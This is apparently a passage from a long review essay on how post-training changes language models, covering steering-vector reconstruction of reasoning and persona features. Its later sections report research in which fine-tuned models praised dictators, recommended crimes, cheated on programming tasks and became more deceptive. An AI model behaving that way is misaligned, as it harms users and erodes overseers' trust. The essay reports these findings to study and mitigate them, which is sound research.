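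Adding a single vector to the base model's activations at layer 12 had a similar effect. The vector was the average difference between the fine-tuned and base models' activations at the end of prompts without cues. With it, the base model gave the cued answer on 87% of the test prompts, compared with 18% for a random direction. Like the models with 200 examples, the altered model was less accurate than the full chat model on prompts without cues.

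### What reinforcement learning adds

Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 have public checkpoints from several stages of training, including after DPO and after a final stage of RL. Gupta and colleagues measured susceptibility, the increase in the probability of the wrong option when the cue appears. Susceptibility rose from DPO to RL in 12 of 13 tests. The exception was the 70-billion-parameter Tulu model, where RL had changed the weights 45 times less than in the smaller Tulu model. Most of the increases were below 0.08, and 11 were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

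To test whether attention accounts for the increase, they gave the DPO and RL checkpoints the same prompt and recorded where every head attended. They then ran one checkpoint with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers, just below the first of the heads that attend mainly to the cued letter. The values that the heads move, and all other computation, still came from the receiving model. The effect of the swap is

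M = (susceptibility after the swap − the receiver's own) / (the donor's − the receiver's own)

M is 0 when the swap has no effect and 1 when it makes the receiver as susceptible as the donor. With a cue such as "I think the answer is B", M was 0.72 and 0.73 in the two directions in Tulu and 0.61 and 0.62 in OLMo. The absolute effect is small. The gap between checkpoints was about 0.06 in a closely related test, so closing 70% of it would shift the probability by about four percentage points.

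Replacing the attention of six whole layers is a large intervention, and any swap of this size might have worked. To test this, Gupta and colleagues swapped other sets of layers as controls. They had already set a rule that swapping the six middle layers had to move more than twice as much of the difference as the strongest control. In Tulu, the middle layers failed this test. Random sets that included layer 17 moved 63% to 74% of the difference.

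Layer 17 contains an important head from the cue-following circuit, so the researchers ran new controls that avoided this layer as well. All 20 random sets in each model now moved less than 30% of the effect in either direction. This is a good result, but the researchers had noticed layer 17's role on the same questions they used for this second round. In Tulu, layer 17 alone moved 64% to 68% of the effect. The shares for the two regions add up to more than 100%, so they can't be separate portions of the effect.

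RL apparently acts on more than the heads that attend to the cued letter. Changing how strongly those heads attend to the cue accounted for none of the difference between checkpoints in Tulu and 36% to 37% of it in OLMo. The middle layers matter in the base models too. When Gupta and colleagues raised these layers' attention to the cue from zero to four times its normal level, susceptibility rose from 0.05 to 0.23 in Llama. In OLMo it rose from 0.02 to 0.34, then dipped to 0.32. This suggests that RL strengthened an existing influence, though swapping whole attention patterns can't rule out a new step within those layers.

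The results failed 13 of the rules that Gupta and colleagues had set in advance, and the paper lists every failure. Several were narrow, such as the dip in OLMo. The more important failures were in the first controls in Tulu and in a later test with new cue types, where one random set of layers moved 47% of the difference, above the 30% limit. The log of these rules has no external timestamps, so readers have to trust the dates.

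Gupta and colleagues also cite *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2026). It reports that activity becomes more intense after RL and spreads more evenly over the connections, while changes after DPO are weaker or inconsistent. Stronger use of existing circuits would make activity more intense, and a wider spread could mean that more components take part. Measurements of intensity can't show whether those components carry out the old steps or new ones.

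RL doesn't have a fixed effect on susceptibility either. Meta's chat model starts from the same base as Tulu, but its susceptibility is about 0.15 lower than the final Tulu checkpoint's. The same pretrained circuit can therefore end up with more or less influence, depending on later training.

### Answers without lettered options

The circuit explains much less when the model answers in its own words. Gupta and colleagues asked open trivia questions in which the user stated a wrong belief, and compared the probabilities of the right and wrong answers. Patching the circuit's heads reversed 15.6% of the switches in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 1.3% to 7.1% for random sets of heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reversed 4 of 56 switches, one more than the best random set. Patching only a smaller group of the circuit's heads reversed 10 of the 56.

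It has a larger role when the model withdraws a correct answer after a user challenges it. Patching reversed 75% of these withdrawals in Gemma and 44% in Llama, against the researchers' target of 50%. The spider message has no lettered options and comes before the model has answered, so it is closer to the trivia questions. If fine-tuning changed the model's answer to that message from "Yes" to "No", most of the change probably happened outside these heads.

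## Rebuilding a trained model's behaviour from its base model

Researchers can also try to rebuild a trained model's behaviour from its base model. They leave the base model's weights unchanged, add something simple to its activations and measure how much of the trained model's behaviour appears. The single vector that made a base Llama model follow misleading cues was a small example.

If a few simple additions make the base model almost as capable as the trained one, the base model presumably had most of the necessary machinery already. Training would then have changed mainly when the model uses that machinery, which is a change of use. Most of this research concerns reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering and solve far more mathematics problems than their base models do. The usual measure is gap recovery, the share of the trained model's improvement that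 the rebuilt model, or hybrid, achieves:

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (trained − base)

### A steering vector for each kind of step

In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) controlled the reasoning habits of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning models fine-tuned on text written by that stronger model. One such habit is backtracking, where the model abandons one approach and tries another. For each habit, they took the average activation around sentences showing it and subtracted the overall average, which gave a direction called a steering vector. Adding the backtracking vector to the models' activations made them backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less. But these models already had the habit, so the experiment provides little evidence about their base models.

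Constructive model diffing is a method for inducing such habits in the base model. Its developers collected about 430,000 sentences that trained models had written while working through questions, and averaged the activations over each sentence. For each model, they then trained a sparse autoencoder with only 5 to 15 features, far fewer than usual, so that each feature would group sentences that do a similar job into a category, such as algebraic manipulations or declarations of the final answer. A language model named the categories. When a person labelled one model's 15 categories without seeing those names, eight labels matched exactly and six matched partly.

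The next step is to fit one steering vector per category in the base model. The base model reads a solution by the trained model, and the developers find the positions where its top prediction differs from the trained model's token. At those positions, they replace the base model's activation h with

h + α v_c

where v_c is the vector for category c and α is a strength that a small extra network computes from h. Training adjusts the vectors and this small network to make the trained model's token more likely. The base model's own weights stay frozen.

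When the hybrid solves a new problem, the base model writes the text, and the trained model's activations on that text determine which steering vector to apply and when. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the hybrids steered 5% to 12% of tokens when the trained model was trained with RL, and 12% to 23% in the other cases.

One MATH500 problem asks for the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| if ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. The base model Qwen2.5-32B got it wrong. With steering, it first got 1, wrote that this seemed too low, and then tried a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, which gives the correct answer of 17.

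### Nine pairs of models

The hybrids cover nine pairs of base and trained models. Four of the trained models are RL models from Open-Reasoner-Zero, four are SFT models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the ninth, QwQ-32B, had both RL and SFT.

| Training | Trained models | Gap recovery |
|---|---|---|
| RL | Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B and 32B | about 76% |
| SFT distillation | R1-Distill 1.5B, 8B, 14B and 32B | about 11% |
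| Both | QwQ-32B | about 20% |

They conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms the base model already has, whereas distillation installs new ones. They also point out that the vectors fit the RL models' text much better than the distilled models' text. This isn't really separate evidence, because the hybrids use those same vectors, and vectors that fit badly will usually make a bad hybrid.

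The first version of this work, an October 2025 preprint, concluded instead that reasoning models in general learn when to use existing mechanisms, and suggested that distillation might work the same way. It covered only QwQ-32B and the four distilled models, with no separate group of RL models.

Their best result in that version was for QwQ-32B on MATH500. The base model solved 63.4% of the problems, the hybrid 84.4% and QwQ-32B itself 86.4%, so the hybrid recovered

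(84.4 − 63.4) / (86.4 − 63.4) = 21.0 / 23.0 = 91%

On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the hybrid recovered 58% of the gap for the same pair. In the later version, recovery for QwQ-32B was only about 20%. Both versions used the same two models, so gap recovery must depend heavily on how researchers build and prompt the hybrid. The first version tried several steering strengths and kept the token to which the trained model gave the highest probability, whereas the later version used a small network to set the strength. The prompt also changed from a request for a chain of thought to a bare question and answer format.

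The recovery percentage is also unstable when the base and trained models have similar scores. For the 32B distilled model on GSM8K, the first version reported 82% recovery, but the two models were only 2.2 points apart. If the hybrid had scored 0.4 points lower, recovery would have been 64%.

The first version also tested which parts of the hybrid mattered. The hybrid used one general vector in addition to the category vectors. With the general vector alone, and no information about which kind of step should come next, the hybrid for QwQ-32B solved 76.8% of the MATH500 problems, closing 58% of the gap. When the hybrid chose its categories at random, it solved 77.8%. Choosing the right categories therefore added 6.6 points, or 29% of the gap, so most of the recovery in this pair didn't depend on that choice.

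### What the trained model contributes

The main weakness in the argument is that the hybrid uses the trained model while it works. Knowing when to check a result, or when to split a problem into cases, can be a large part of being good at mathematics. Some of the hybrid's success may therefore come from decisions that the base model couldn't have made.

The developers argued in the first version that 15 vectors hold too little information to supply answers to hundreds of different problems. That is true of the vectors, but the trained model also selects when to apply each one, and those choices differ from problem to problem. If a solution is 500 tokens long and the trained model steers 12% of them, choosing among 15 categories each time, its 60 choices can carry at most 60 × log₂ 15, or about 234 bits. A three-digit answer needs only about 10. There is no evidence that the trained model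 passes answers on in this way, but the small number of vectors doesn't rule out a substantial contribution from the trained model.

Experiments that borrow tokens instead of activations show how much the other model can contribute. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026), a base model with 0.6 billion parameters wrote about 92% of each solution, and a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters wrote the other 8%, at points where the two disagreed strongly. The pair recovered most of the larger model's reasoning ability and did better than the small model's own post-trained version. High recovery in this setup shows that the base model can carry on from the larger model's decisions, which is a weaker claim than that it had the larger model's skill all along.

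Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried to separate the timing of an intervention from its content. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with RL and tested it on 120 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition. The base model solved 10.00% on average and the RL model 19.32%. They then had the base model write the answers, but inserted the RL model's preferred token wherever the two models' preferences differed. These insertions, at about 4% of positions, raised accuracy to 18.44%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from RL.

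The borrowed tokens affected far more than 4% of the solution, because the base model continued from each one. They also increased the average length of its solutions from 3,248 tokens to 6,217, compared with 6,504 for the RL model.

Every hybrid solution began with "Alright", the RL model's usual opening. Forcing the base model to start with that word alone raised accuracy to 13.23%, which is 35% of the gain. To separate timing from content, Zhang and colleagues then kept this opening and the same rule for when to intervene, but inserted the base model's preferred token instead of sampling one. Accuracy was 14.74%, only 1.5 points better than with the opening alone, while using the RL model's tokens added 5.2 points. Timing alone was therefore not enough to reproduce the benefit, and fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not reproduce it either.

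*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result. Replacing the base model's tokens with the RL model's at 1% to 4% of positions reproduced the RL model's accuracy, but using random alternatives from the base model's 20 most likely tokens gave no improvement. In these experiments, the base model's own uncertainty was a good enough guide to where the replacements should go, but the RL model was still needed to choose them.

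The apparent conflict with the claim that RL teaches a model when to use its mechanisms is partly a matter of wording. If the RL model chooses "However" where the base model would choose "Therefore", the choice of word is also a choice to check the result at that point. The check itself may still work as it does in the base model. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* takes the results to mean that RL selects among things the base model can already do. The results fit that reading, but token replacement can't show whether the RL model makes its choice through a small adjustment to an old mechanism or through an entirely new one.

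Replacing tokens in the other direction also suggests that the same few decisions are important. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) inserted a small number of base-model tokens into an RL model's solutions, and the gains from RL quickly disappeared. The RL model's own steps between those tokens evidently weren't enough to correct the solution.

Interventions that don't need an adviser give clearer evidence about the base model. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that a base model can do almost as well as its RL-trained counterpart when researchers choose only the first two tokens of its answer. Two fixed tokens can't carry information about a particular problem, so the base model did the reasoning in those cases. The effect was smaller on Zhang and colleagues' harder AIME problems, where "Alright, I" was no better than "Alright". How much of the gain from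 RL training an opening can recover probably depends on how hard the problems are for the base model.

### What low recovery means

The 11% recovery for distilled models is as hard to interpret as the 76% for RL models. SFT may have installed new mechanisms, or steering vectors may be too crude to reproduce what SFT did. Within a category, the method can change a vector's strength but not its direction. If the right adjustment depends on the details of the problem, a single vector will reproduce it poorly, even if the base model already contains all the necessary steps.

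The tool seems to have worked poorly on some distilled models. In the 14B pair, two categories, restating the problem and brief remarks about the model's own thinking, accounted for 99% of the steering on MATH500. The hybrid for the 32B distilled model steered about twice as many tokens on MATH500 as the hybrid for the 32B RL model, so too little steering can't explain the lower recovery for distilled models.

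The comparison also confounds the training method with the training text. Open-Reasoner-Zero models learned from their own solutions, which started out as the base model's solutions. The distilled models learned to imitate R1, a much larger model with its own style. One control would be to train a base model by SFT on solutions from an Open-Reasoner-Zero model, then rebuild the trained model's behaviour from the base model. If recovery stayed near 76%, the low figure for distilled models would reflect the text they imitated rather than SFT itself.

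### A direction that only the trained model acts on

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that distillation adds something. They studied backtracking by comparing base Llama-3.1-8B with the version distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

Ward and colleagues ran both models on the same reasoning traces, which the distilled model had generated. For each model, they averaged the activations 8 to 13 tokens before the distilled model backtracked and subtracted the average over the full traces. At layer 10, the two resulting vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. The base model's activations therefore already contained some information about the moments that lead up to backtracking, although the base model hadn't generated the traces.

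Ward and colleagues then added each vector to each model's activations. Both vectors made the distilled model backtrack more, and the one from the base model worked about as well as the other. Neither vector, at any strength they tried, made the base model backtrack.

The vector from the base model presumably represents something more abstract than the word "wait", perhaps doubt about the current approach. It barely points towards that word in the unembedding matrix, so it doesn't simply make the word more likely. After distillation, later layers respond to the vector by making the model change course. The base model could already turn the feature for false claims about baking into a false answer, but in this case the response to an existing representation seems to be new, which would make this partly a change of mechanism.

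Ward and colleagues measured backtracking under steering by counting how often a model wrote "wait" or "hmm". This could miss cases where a base model reconsidered its approach without using either word, although they checked the measure against human and GPT-4o judgements and found it acceptable. They also tested only vectors made from average differences. A vector trained specifically to make the base model backtrack might have worked, since trained vectors in constructive model diffing appear to have led Qwen2.5-32B to question its first answer.

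The direction is also only part of the mechanism. It was active throughout the distilled model's text, sometimes where the model didn't backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracked when it was inactive. Random noise also made the model write "wait" somewhat more often, though the vector had a clearly larger effect. Ward and colleagues studied a single pair of models and present the result as an existence proof.

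### Vectors trained by reinforcement learning

Trained vectors can also improve the base model without an adviser. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze a model's weights, added one vector after each layer, and trained the vectors with RL, rewarding correct answers. Each vector is the same at every position in every text, so it carries no information about when to use a particular skill.

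On GSM8K, the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.63%. It scored 73.84% with the vectors and 78.91% when RL could change all its weights. These figures exaggerate how much reasoning the vectors unlocked, because an answer counted only if it was in a special box command. The base model's score near zero probably means that it rarely used the box, so part of the gain with the vectors must have come from using it more often.

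*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026), a later study with a stronger starting model, is more informative. The table shows its accuracy results as percentages, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks. "Greedy" means that the model always picks its most probable token, and the other columns use ordinary sampling. The Llama model had already gone through instruction tuning, so it isn't strictly a base model.

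| Starting model | Unchanged, sampled | Unchanged, greedy | With vectors | Full RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 14.3 | 24.8 | 42.9 | 43.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 11.7 | 21.5 | 25.8 | 26.4 |

The vectors recover 97% of the gain in Qwen and 96% in Llama, measured from the base model's score with sampling. But greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, achieves 36% of the gain in Qwen and 67% in Llama without changing either model. Much of RL's effect on Llama was therefore to make it less random. Even measured from the greedy score, the vectors recover 95% of the remaining gain in Qwen and 88% in Llama.

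Sinii and colleagues also trained vectors in one layer at a time. No later layer processes the vector in Qwen's last layer, so it can only shift the scores of the next tokens, which makes it a read-out change. This vector raised accuracy from 14.3% to 29.4%, about half the gain from full RL. It mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To", and starting the unchanged model's answer with that word gave about three quarters of the same improvement.

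A read-out change can therefore greatly improve written reasoning. As with the spider message, the model processes the prompt exactly as before, and only the text that follows is different. Someone who compared only the finished solutions might well attribute the improvement to new internal mechanisms. The last-layer vector helped Llama much less, so the size of the effect varies between models.

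Vectors in earlier layers had more effect. One in Qwen's layer 14 reached 40.0%, and its effect passes through half the network before it reaches the read-out. Such a vector could make the model carry out a step it had never carried out before, although Sinii's team assumed in 2025 that a steering vector can only amplify features the network already has. Suppose a neuron computes max(0, x − 5), and x never exceeds 3 on ordinary text, so the neuron always outputs 0. If a vector adds 4 to x, the neuron becomes active whenever x was above 1. With the same weights, it now distinguishes cases that it had never distinguished before. Whether trained vectors do this on a large scale is unknown, so near-complete recovery doesn't prove that every step was already in use.

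This also does not show that full RL works in the same way as the vectors. Vectors in different layers of Qwen often reached similar accuracy, but Sinii and colleagues found that an early vector's effect, once it reached a later layer, was nearly perpendicular to the vector trained there. They concluded that different layers rely on different learned mechanisms. If two vectors in the same model can produce similar gains by different means, a set of vectors and full RL can also produce similar gains by different means.

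## What "psychology" could mean, and how each meaning can be tested

Claims about a model's psychology are even harder to assess than claims about its mechanisms, because "psychology" can mean at least four things. Researchers can measure all of them, but a change in outputs guarantees a change in only one, and only if the outputs change across many situations.

### Four things to measure

People who talk about a model's psychology often mean its dispositions, or what it tends to do across many situations. A chatbot is deferential in this sense if it usually gives in to mistaken users, whatever the subject. A new answer to the spider message doesn't show that this disposition has changed, because the chatbot may have learned something only about spiders. Researchers need to test both checkpoints on other claims, such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia, right?", and in other formats. If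 the checkpoints answer differently across a broad range of such prompts, the disposition has changed, because a disposition is just a pattern of behavior.

Others mean an internal representation of a trait, where the representation causes the behaviour. For deference, this might be a direction in the activations that is strongly active when the model gives in to users, and that makes it give in more when researchers add it. Such a trait has changed if the direction is more or less active on the same text, or if adding it has a different effect. A changed output doesn't imply either change, because an edit to the read-out can turn "Yes" into "No" without altering any earlier activation. The test has to include adding the direction, known as steering, because a direction could correlate with deference without causing it.

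"Psychology" can also mean the model's mechanism, the process by which it reaches an answer. A read-out edit also leaves the mechanism unchanged, so a changed output doesn't necessarily mean that the mechanism has changed. To detect a change in mechanism, researchers have to intervene on the components in both checkpoints.

Finally, "psychology" could mean any representation a model has of itself. When it reads a conversation, its activations may encode what kind of speaker the assistant is, and that information may affect what it says about the assistant. Training on corrected facts could leave this representation unchanged. Developers could also train a chatbot to call itself frank while it still agrees with everyone, so a new self-description isn't enough evidence of an internal change. A convincing test would have to find the internal state behind the description and show that it had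 changed.

### A machine that looks up its replies

The philosopher Ned Block gave the classic argument for separating behaviour from process in "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981). He imagined a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour because its programmers have listed every sensible conversation of that length. When a user types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins the same way and types the next line. Its replies would be as sensible as a person's, but Block argued that it would have no intelligence of its own. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it, a view he called psychologism.

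If the machine's owners rewrote every polite reply in the list as a rude one, the machine would have very different dispositions, but it would still find each reply by the same search. Outputs can therefore change greatly, even across every possible conversation, without any change in the process that produces them.

Zenon Pylyshyn drew a related distinction in *Computation and Cognition* (1984). Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They are strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. One way to test for strong equivalence is to compare how long the systems take on different inputs. A program that multiplies by repeated addition needs about ten times as many steps to add ninety sevens as to add nine, while a program that uses long multiplication needs only slightly more steps for 90 × 7 than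 for 9 × 7. Timing is little help with a standard transformer, which sends each token through the same number of layers however hard the question is. Activation patching is more useful because it shows which intermediate results the answer depends on.

Some philosophers hold that a psychological trait is nothing more than behaviour. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle argued that to call people vain is to say how they tend to act, not to report a hidden cause of their actions. By this standard, a chatbot that no longer gives in to mistaken users on any subject has become less deferential, whatever changed inside it. Functionalists take an intermediate position and define a mental state by its causes and effects, including its effects on other mental states. Two models could then share a state even if different attention heads produce it in each, but a machine that only looks up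 replies may have no such states.

Defenders of behavioural tests also point out that Block's machine could never exist. Even if a user could say only 1,000 sensible things at each of 20 turns, the list would need 1,000²⁰ (10⁶⁰) conversations, and the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Any real system that converses so well must compute its replies using fewer resources, so good conversation is evidence of some organised process. Block replied that his argument only requires the machine to be possible in principle.

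Ryle's view is reasonable for words like "deferential", but it does not apply to claims about reasoning, which are claims about steps. Even someone who cares only about dispositions has a practical reason to look for their causes, because nobody can test every situation, and the cause of a behaviour may determine what the model does in untested ones.

### Bad code, bad advice and wider misbehaviour

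Fine-tuning on one narrow behaviour can change a model's dispositions in situations unrelated to the training. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant supplying insecure code, and the model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when answering unrelated questions. Most of its answers were still acceptable. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, and 6% on a set of 48 that they had fixed in advance.

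The most important control used nearly identical code but presented it as material for a course on computer security, and the wider misalignment largely disappeared. Learning to write insecure code was evidently not enough to cause it.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and used GPT-4o to write correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They then fine-tuned each copy of GPT-4o on one kind of answer in one field and tested it on 44 prompts. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. For example, when a user asked for ways to make money quickly, a model fine-tuned on bad advice about cars suggested robbing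 a bank. Every set of wrong answers made the model misaligned, and no set of correct answers did.

The effect does not depend on undoing a model's safety training, because a version of GPT-4o without that training became misaligned to a similar degree. It also appeared when Wang and colleagues used RL to reward the reasoning model o3-mini for inaccurate answers. A reward carries much less information than a written answer, so they argue that general misalignment must be "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

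The misalignment is also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model that had learned insecure code on only 120 examples of secure code, which lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%. The same number of examples of correct health advice lowered it to 0.5%. This fast recovery might suggest that the original training had switched on something that further training could just as easily switch off, though *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that fast realignment in its own experiments was largely an artefact of response length. When the experimenters matched the lengths of the aligned and misaligned examples, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. The paper describes the whole phenomenon as more brittle than earlier work implied.

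These studies still show a real change in dispositions, even if its size depends heavily on the data and the test questions. A developer who trains a model to answer differently on one subject can't assume that its answers on other subjects will stay the same. Some of the variation between questions may come from the original model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's activations on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning and could predict from them how aligned its answers would be afterwards.

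### The assistant as one character among many

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) suggests why training on a narrow task might change a model's behavior more broadly. To predict the next words of a novel or an online argument, a base model needs to predict what particular people would say, so it learns to simulate many characters, or personas. In a chatbot conversation, the model writes the lines of a character called the Assistant. Post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a base model into a chatbot, refines this character's traits rather than building a new kind of mind from scratch.

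Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, say this general idea is not original to them. They compare the language model to an author and the Assistant to a character in the author's story. They think it makes sense to discuss the Assistant's beliefs and goals, as we might discuss Hamlet's, but are more cautious about attributing beliefs or goals to the language model itself. If they are right, fine-tuning can greatly change the character's psychology while mostly reusing the machinery that simulates characters, which would be a very large change in how that machinery is used.

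Some of their best evidence comes from strange generalisations. When researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it also began to answer other questions as if it were in the 19th century, and said that the United States had 38 states. These answers have little in common with the bird names, except that a person who used those names would probably have lived at that time. In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model replied in German, although the training had only described this behaviour and included no examples of German replies.

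They also point to human-sounding behaviour that developers had no obvious reason to train. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, has written about "our ancestors" when explaining why people crave sugar, and a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. This is weaker evidence, because nearly any account of a system trained on human writing would predict that it sometimes writes like a human.

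Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually transfer well to its chat version. Lu and colleagues found an "Assistant Axis", a direction in the activations of chat models that separates the Assistant from less assistant-like characters. The same direction exists in the corresponding base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional humans. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that probes can detect emotion as accurately in a base model's activations as in those of an instruction-tuned version, and presents this as support for the persona selection model. But the same study found that alignment training rearranged the geometry of these representations.

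Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of evidence may be biased. Representations that a model learned in pretraining may be easier to interpret than those it learned later. If so, researchers will find a disproportionate number of representations from pretraining, and the persona selection model will look better supported than it is.

### What a training example implies about the speaker

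According to Marks and colleagues, training on a reply makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would have written it. A strict version of this idea treats each training example as evidence and uses Bayes' rule:

odds of malice after the example = odds before × P(reply if malicious) / P(reply if well-meaning)

Suppose the model starts with a probability of 1% that the Assistant is malicious, and a malicious programmer is ten times as likely as a well-meaning one to write a certain piece of insecure code. One example raises the probability to 9%, a second to 50% and a third to 91%. Fine-tuning is much messier, and Marks and colleagues think the strict version is probably too strong, but the calculation shows how training on insecure code could lead the model to infer that the Assistant is malicious.

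It also explains why the prompt matters. If the user asked for insecure code, a well-meaning programmer would supply it as readily as a malicious one, so the ratio is close to 1 and the probability of malice stays near 1%. Developers use this in inoculation prompting, which Marks and colleagues credit to Wichers et al. (2025) and Tan et al. (2025). They train the model on the same insecure code but change the user's message to explicitly request a vulnerability, and the model does not become broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting rather than bullying.

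Inoculation prompting is strong evidence that the trained answers do not determine how far a change spreads. It is weaker evidence that the explanation has to involve a character. A request for insecure code also gives the model a cue that it can tie the behaviour to, and ordinary test questions don't contain that cue. The original model may also already be willing to write insecure code on request, so training would have less to change. Researchers could test these alternatives with prompts that contain an equally clear cue but don't make the insecure code any more innocent.

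The original control has not always worked either. Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the insecure code and on the version with an educational purpose. Between 1.8% and 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on the insecure code, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for the educational version, the opposite of the expected result. Nadaf did find that the first training step moved the model towards misaligned answers slightly more when the code had no educational purpose, as expected. But this difference was only about 7% of the effect that the two versions shared, and a first step on ordinary, harmless conversations pushed the model in the same direction more efficiently than either version.

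A LessWrong commenter on *the persona selection model* argued that its supporters could have explained the opposite result equally well. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, so if the model had stayed friendly, supporters could have said that it had learned to imitate a careless programmer. Suppose the model starts with probabilities of 1% for a malicious programmer, 19% for a careless one and 80% for a careful one who never writes insecure code. If the malicious and careless programmers are equally likely to write it, training on insecure code rules out the careful programmer and leaves a 5% chance of malice. Depending on the numbers, the theory can predict a lot of malice or very little.

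One of the authors replied that the code in the training data doesn't look like ordinary carelessness. He estimated that about a sixth of the examples contain an unrequested command that gives every user of a computer full access to a file. He also argued that the theory predicts only that malice will become more common than in the original model, not that it will become common. In the example above, it rises from 1% to 5%. The commenter conceded that the result with the bird names would be harder to explain away, but still wanted surprising predictions made before the experiment. That seems fair, because the theory would be easier to test if its supporters estimated, before training a model, how likely different characters would be to write the training data.

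### Features that represent a character

If the spread of misalignment depends on a persona, researchers should be able to find that persona in the activations. Wang and colleagues looked for it with a sparse autoencoder trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o, using pretraining text. They ran the model on their 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning it on bad data, and ranked the autoencoder's 2.1 million features by how much their average activation had risen. They tested the top 1,000 by steering and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

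Wang and colleagues call the strongest of these features the "toxic persona". In pretraining text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It is also active on jailbreaks that tell the model to play a role. When they added its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations, the model gave misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character. When they subtracted it from the misaligned models' activations, misalignment fell. They limited the steering strength so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent. Several of the other features represent sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

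Steering in both directions is good evidence that these features help cause the misalignment, but it doesn't show that a single evil character explains all of it. Models that had learned different kinds of bad advice misbehaved in different ways, and no single feature reproduced any model's pattern. For instance, adding the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it more inaccurate, even though most of the models had learned to be inaccurate in training.

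The method is also biased toward finding that fine-tuning amplified a direction that already existed, because an autoencoder trained on pretraining text would have no feature for an entirely new one. Wang and colleagues expected the representations to stay similar because their fine-tuning was brief, and they suggest using crosscoders for longer training.

The features can also reveal a change that behavioural tests miss. When 5% of the training examples contained insecure code or bad health advice, the toxic persona feature was substantially more active, but the model's misalignment score was 0%. The score rose above zero only when the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. Another model, which had learned to cheat on programming tasks, also scored 0% although its toxic persona feature was more active. Separate tests found that this model had become more deceptive.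 Misaligned answers may well have become more likely in all these models, but not likely enough to appear in the sampled output.

Fine-tuning on bad advice also suppresses some features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) used the same kind of search to look for the features whose activation fell most. The one that fell most, an "assistant persona" feature, is strongly active on the marker that opens each of the assistant's messages and on clear, practical explanations in web pages. Adding it back to the misaligned models brought misalignment below 1% in all of them, with fewer than 1% of answers incoherent. Many of the features that could realign a model in this way caused only limited misalignment when the researchers subtracted them from the original model. OpenAI therefore suggests that the toxic features drive the misbehaviour and the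 assistant features protect against it.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four open-weight models (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned, and steering misaligned models in the opposite direction returned their rates of misaligned answers almost to the original levels. The researchers also searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text related to these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This supports the idea that the features come from pretraining, though the model did not necessarily learn a feature from the documents that activate it.

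Chen and colleagues (2025) found directions for personality traits more simply, without a sparse autoencoder. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), they told a model to be evil in one system prompt and kind in another, recorded its activations after each, and called the difference a "persona vector".

Marks and colleagues report that Chen's team obtained such vectors for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up, and that adding a vector to the activations produced the trait. Prompts, examples within a conversation and fine-tuning all moved the model's activations along the same vectors. Fine-tuning may therefore make permanent a change that a prompt makes for one conversation. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so it can only use mechanisms the model already has. But fine-tuning could move the activations along the same vectors through steps that no prompt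 would trigger, so the shared vectors don't show that the two methods work in the same way.

### Keeping a persona out of training

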